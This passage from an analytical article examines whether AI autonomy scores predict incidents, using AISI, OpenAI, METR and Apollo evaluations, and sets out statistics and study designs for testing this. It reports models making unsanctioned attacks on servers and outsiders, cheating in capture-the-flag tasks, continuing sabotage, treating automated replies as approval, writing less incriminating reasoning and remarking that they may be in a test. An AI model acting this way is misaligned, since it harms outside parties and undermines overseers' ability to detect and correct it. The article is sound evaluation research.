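Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how often the models' attacks succeed. AISI's percentages are for completed attacks, so they combine how often a model attempts an attack (a) with how often it succeeds (s). If Astra hypothetically succeeded in 90% of its attempts and Sol in 15%, the published rates would imply that Astra made an attempt in about 32% of runs and Sol in 42%. Sol may not really have made more attempts, since AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities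 in general at a higher rate. But the fivefold gap in completed attacks probably exaggerates the difference in how willing the models were to attack.

Another possible explanation is OpenAI's training, which penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, although OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to target the planted-server test or reproduce the July attack. Astra may have learned to leave a suspicious internal server alone without learning to leave a stranger's software project alone. If so, Astra has no single value of a, and a score can't predict its incidents without information about the situation.

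The wording of AISI's instructions made a bigger difference than the choice of model. In AISI results that OpenAI published earlier that month, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded the internet more explicitly. That is a thirtyfold difference for one model, compared with a less than fivefold difference between Astra and Sol.

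Some of the fall from 73 severe flags to 34 could also be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding tasks from the models' written reasoning, and it found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating reasoning. This explanation is less convincing for the planted-server test, because an attack on a server leaves traces whatever the agent writes. Before Astra's release, METR had warned that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

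Astra also wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the coding runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had written this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Apollo found such remarks in about half of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

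A straight line passes through any two points, so with two models the correlation between score and incident rate is always exactly 1 or −1, unless the models tie. For Astra and Sol, the correlation is +1 when incidents are measured in AISI's simulation and −1 when they are measured with OpenAI's planted server. More runs would make each model's rate more precise, but researchers need more models to estimate how scores relate to incident rates.

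### Five models that cheated

The closest thing to a validation study is AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). AISI gave five models the same capture-the-flag evaluations and had an AI monitor check each run for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. All five models cheated without being prompted to. AISI found no correlation between capability and attempted cheating, and suggested that how developers train a model matters a great deal.

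The Decoder published the rates for all five models, each of which had 475 runs. Its earlier coverage of GPT-5.5 included AISI's scores for four of them on expert-level hacking tasks.

| Model | Expert tasks solved | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 11.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 9.1% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. The four models, in order of score, rank second, fourth, first and third for cheating. The differences are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so D is 10 and the correlation is 1 − 60/60, or 0.

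The zero correlation is fragile because the scores of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are within the margin of error of each other, and swapping them would change the correlation to −0.4. A model's developer seems to predict cheating better than its score does. All three OpenAI models, including Sol at 12.6%, cheated more often than both Anthropic models. Within each company, the higher-scoring model cheated less where the scores allow a comparison.

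Models don't necessarily rank in the same order on other types of misbehaviour. In separate tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to show this behaviour. Mythos Preview behaved better than Opus 4.7 on cheating but worse on sabotage. A study that counted both as incidents could rank either model as worse, depending on how many tests of each kind it included.

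The cheating study is the best available evidence on the first link, from scores to incidents, because it gave the models the same tasks and recorded the number of runs. Its main weaknesses are that it covered few models and that its monitor may have missed some cheating, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. Most of the cheating was also much milder than an attack on another organisation. Sol attempted to cheat in about one run in eight in the study, but in AISI's July incident it took unsanctioned action against outsiders in one run of 35.

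### How often chance would produce a pattern

Even if four models' incident rates rose in exactly the same order as their autonomy scores, the match could be due to chance. Four models can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and if scores had nothing to do with incidents, each order would be equally likely. A perfect match would then occur once in 24 times, or about 4% of the time. If the researcher would also have reported a perfect reverse order, the chance of one or the other is one in 12.

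In AISI's supply-chain simulation, the attack rate rises with each newer model, but the simulation covers only three models, which would fall in that order by chance one time in six. A chance match becomes more likely if a researcher looks at many kinds of behaviour and reports the most striking one. With four models and six independent measures of misbehaviour, the probability that at least one measure ranks the models in the same order as their autonomy scores by chance is 1 − (23/24)⁶, or about 22%.

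A study of this kind needs far more models. Researchers need about 20 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .60 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 47 for a correlation of .40, as in the hiring example. These figures assume that the models are independent, which several versions from one developer are not.

A correlation is harder to detect among only the newest models because their scores are close together, which weakens the correlation. If the correlation is .40 across all models but the study includes only a group whose scores vary half as much, the expected correlation falls to about .21, and the required number of models rises to about 170. Including older, weaker models would help, but developers may also have trained those models differently.

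### Models with no incidents

A model with no recorded incidents may still have an incident rate above zero, and the rule of three estimates how high that rate could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no incident in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level.

For the five models that had 44 clean runs between them in AISI's July test, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/44, or 6.8%. (The figure of about 8% comes from a slightly wider, two-sided interval.) The 6.8% limit is well below the 21% for Mythos 5, so the five probably behaved better as a group.

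We can say much less about each model separately. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine. The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 28% on the incident rate of a model with nine clean runs, which is higher than the rate for Mythos 5. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would get through nine independent runs without an incident about 12% of the time.

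The same applies to GPT-5.5, which made no attacks in the supply-chain simulation. If AISI ran the simulation 48 times, the rule gives an upper limit of 6.3%, the same as the rate AISI reported for Sol. If Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally likely to attack, all three attacks would come from the same model about a quarter of the time. The simulation distinguishes Astra from the other two models reasonably well but doesn't show that Sol is more likely to attack than GPT-5.5.

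### What an adequate study would need

No published study appears to have used enough models and proper controls to test whether autonomy scores predict incidents, but existing work suggests how to do it.

The researchers would first measure autonomy on tasks not used to count incidents. They would check the runs for cheating and publish the scores under all three of METR's treatments. If the relationship between autonomy and incidents changed direction between treatments, as in the invented example, they could not claim that autonomy predicted incidents.

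The researchers would then put every model in the same situations, with the same tools, instructions, budget and permissions. OpenAI's planted server is a good template for a fixed opportunity, and OpenAI's method of continuing old conversations would let them include ordinary work. They should use several kinds of opportunity, because the ranking of Astra and Sol reversed when the test changed, and they should record attempts and successes separately. A score that predicts only success could still be useful, but operators would need to know that it doesn't predict which model is likely to try.

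The number of runs needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. The study would need about 380 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 6%. AISI's 475 runs per model were therefore enough for cheating, but studying rarer and more serious behaviour would take many more.

A validation study has to log and review every run, including runs with no alert. This is feasible on a large scale. Anthropic later scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. A validation study would need a broader first scan, because an agent can deceive its user or disable a monitor without using the internet.

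The researchers also need to write down what counts as an incident before they see any results. AISI's July test shows how much judgement this can involve. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. AISI had intended to limit the agents to the simulated networks, so it classed two of Sol's actions as unsanctioned. That reading is reasonable, but another rater might have counted only violations of the written instructions.

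Astra's requests for permission raise a similar problem. In AISI's simulation, it often asked before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, and that Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A rule that excused any attack after such a reply would improve Astra's record and leave the other two unchanged. The researchers should decide whether to count these attacks before they know which model would benefit.

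Raters shouldn't know which model produced a run or what it scored. A model's style can give it away even when its name is removed, so at least two raters should judge each serious case. They should rate the actions before reading the model's written reasoning. Testers don't always have full access to that reasoning. AISI lacked it for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Apollo lacked it for Sol. Even with access, raters would have more evidence against a model that writes openly about breaking a rule than against one that breaks it without saying so.

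Finally, the researchers should hold out later models. They could fit the relationship on models released up to a certain date, publish a forecast of incidents in the next five or ten models based on their autonomy scores, and only then test those models. This most closely matches how people would use the scores as a warning.

The forecast should also have to beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that a new model will misbehave as often as its developer's previous one. In AISI's cheating study, the three OpenAI models had rates between 11.4% and 14.1%, so this assumption would have been off by less than three percentage points. It would have been far off for Astra on the planted server, where the previous model's rate was 55.4% and Astra's was zero. But a forecast based on rising capability alone would have predicted an even higher rate.
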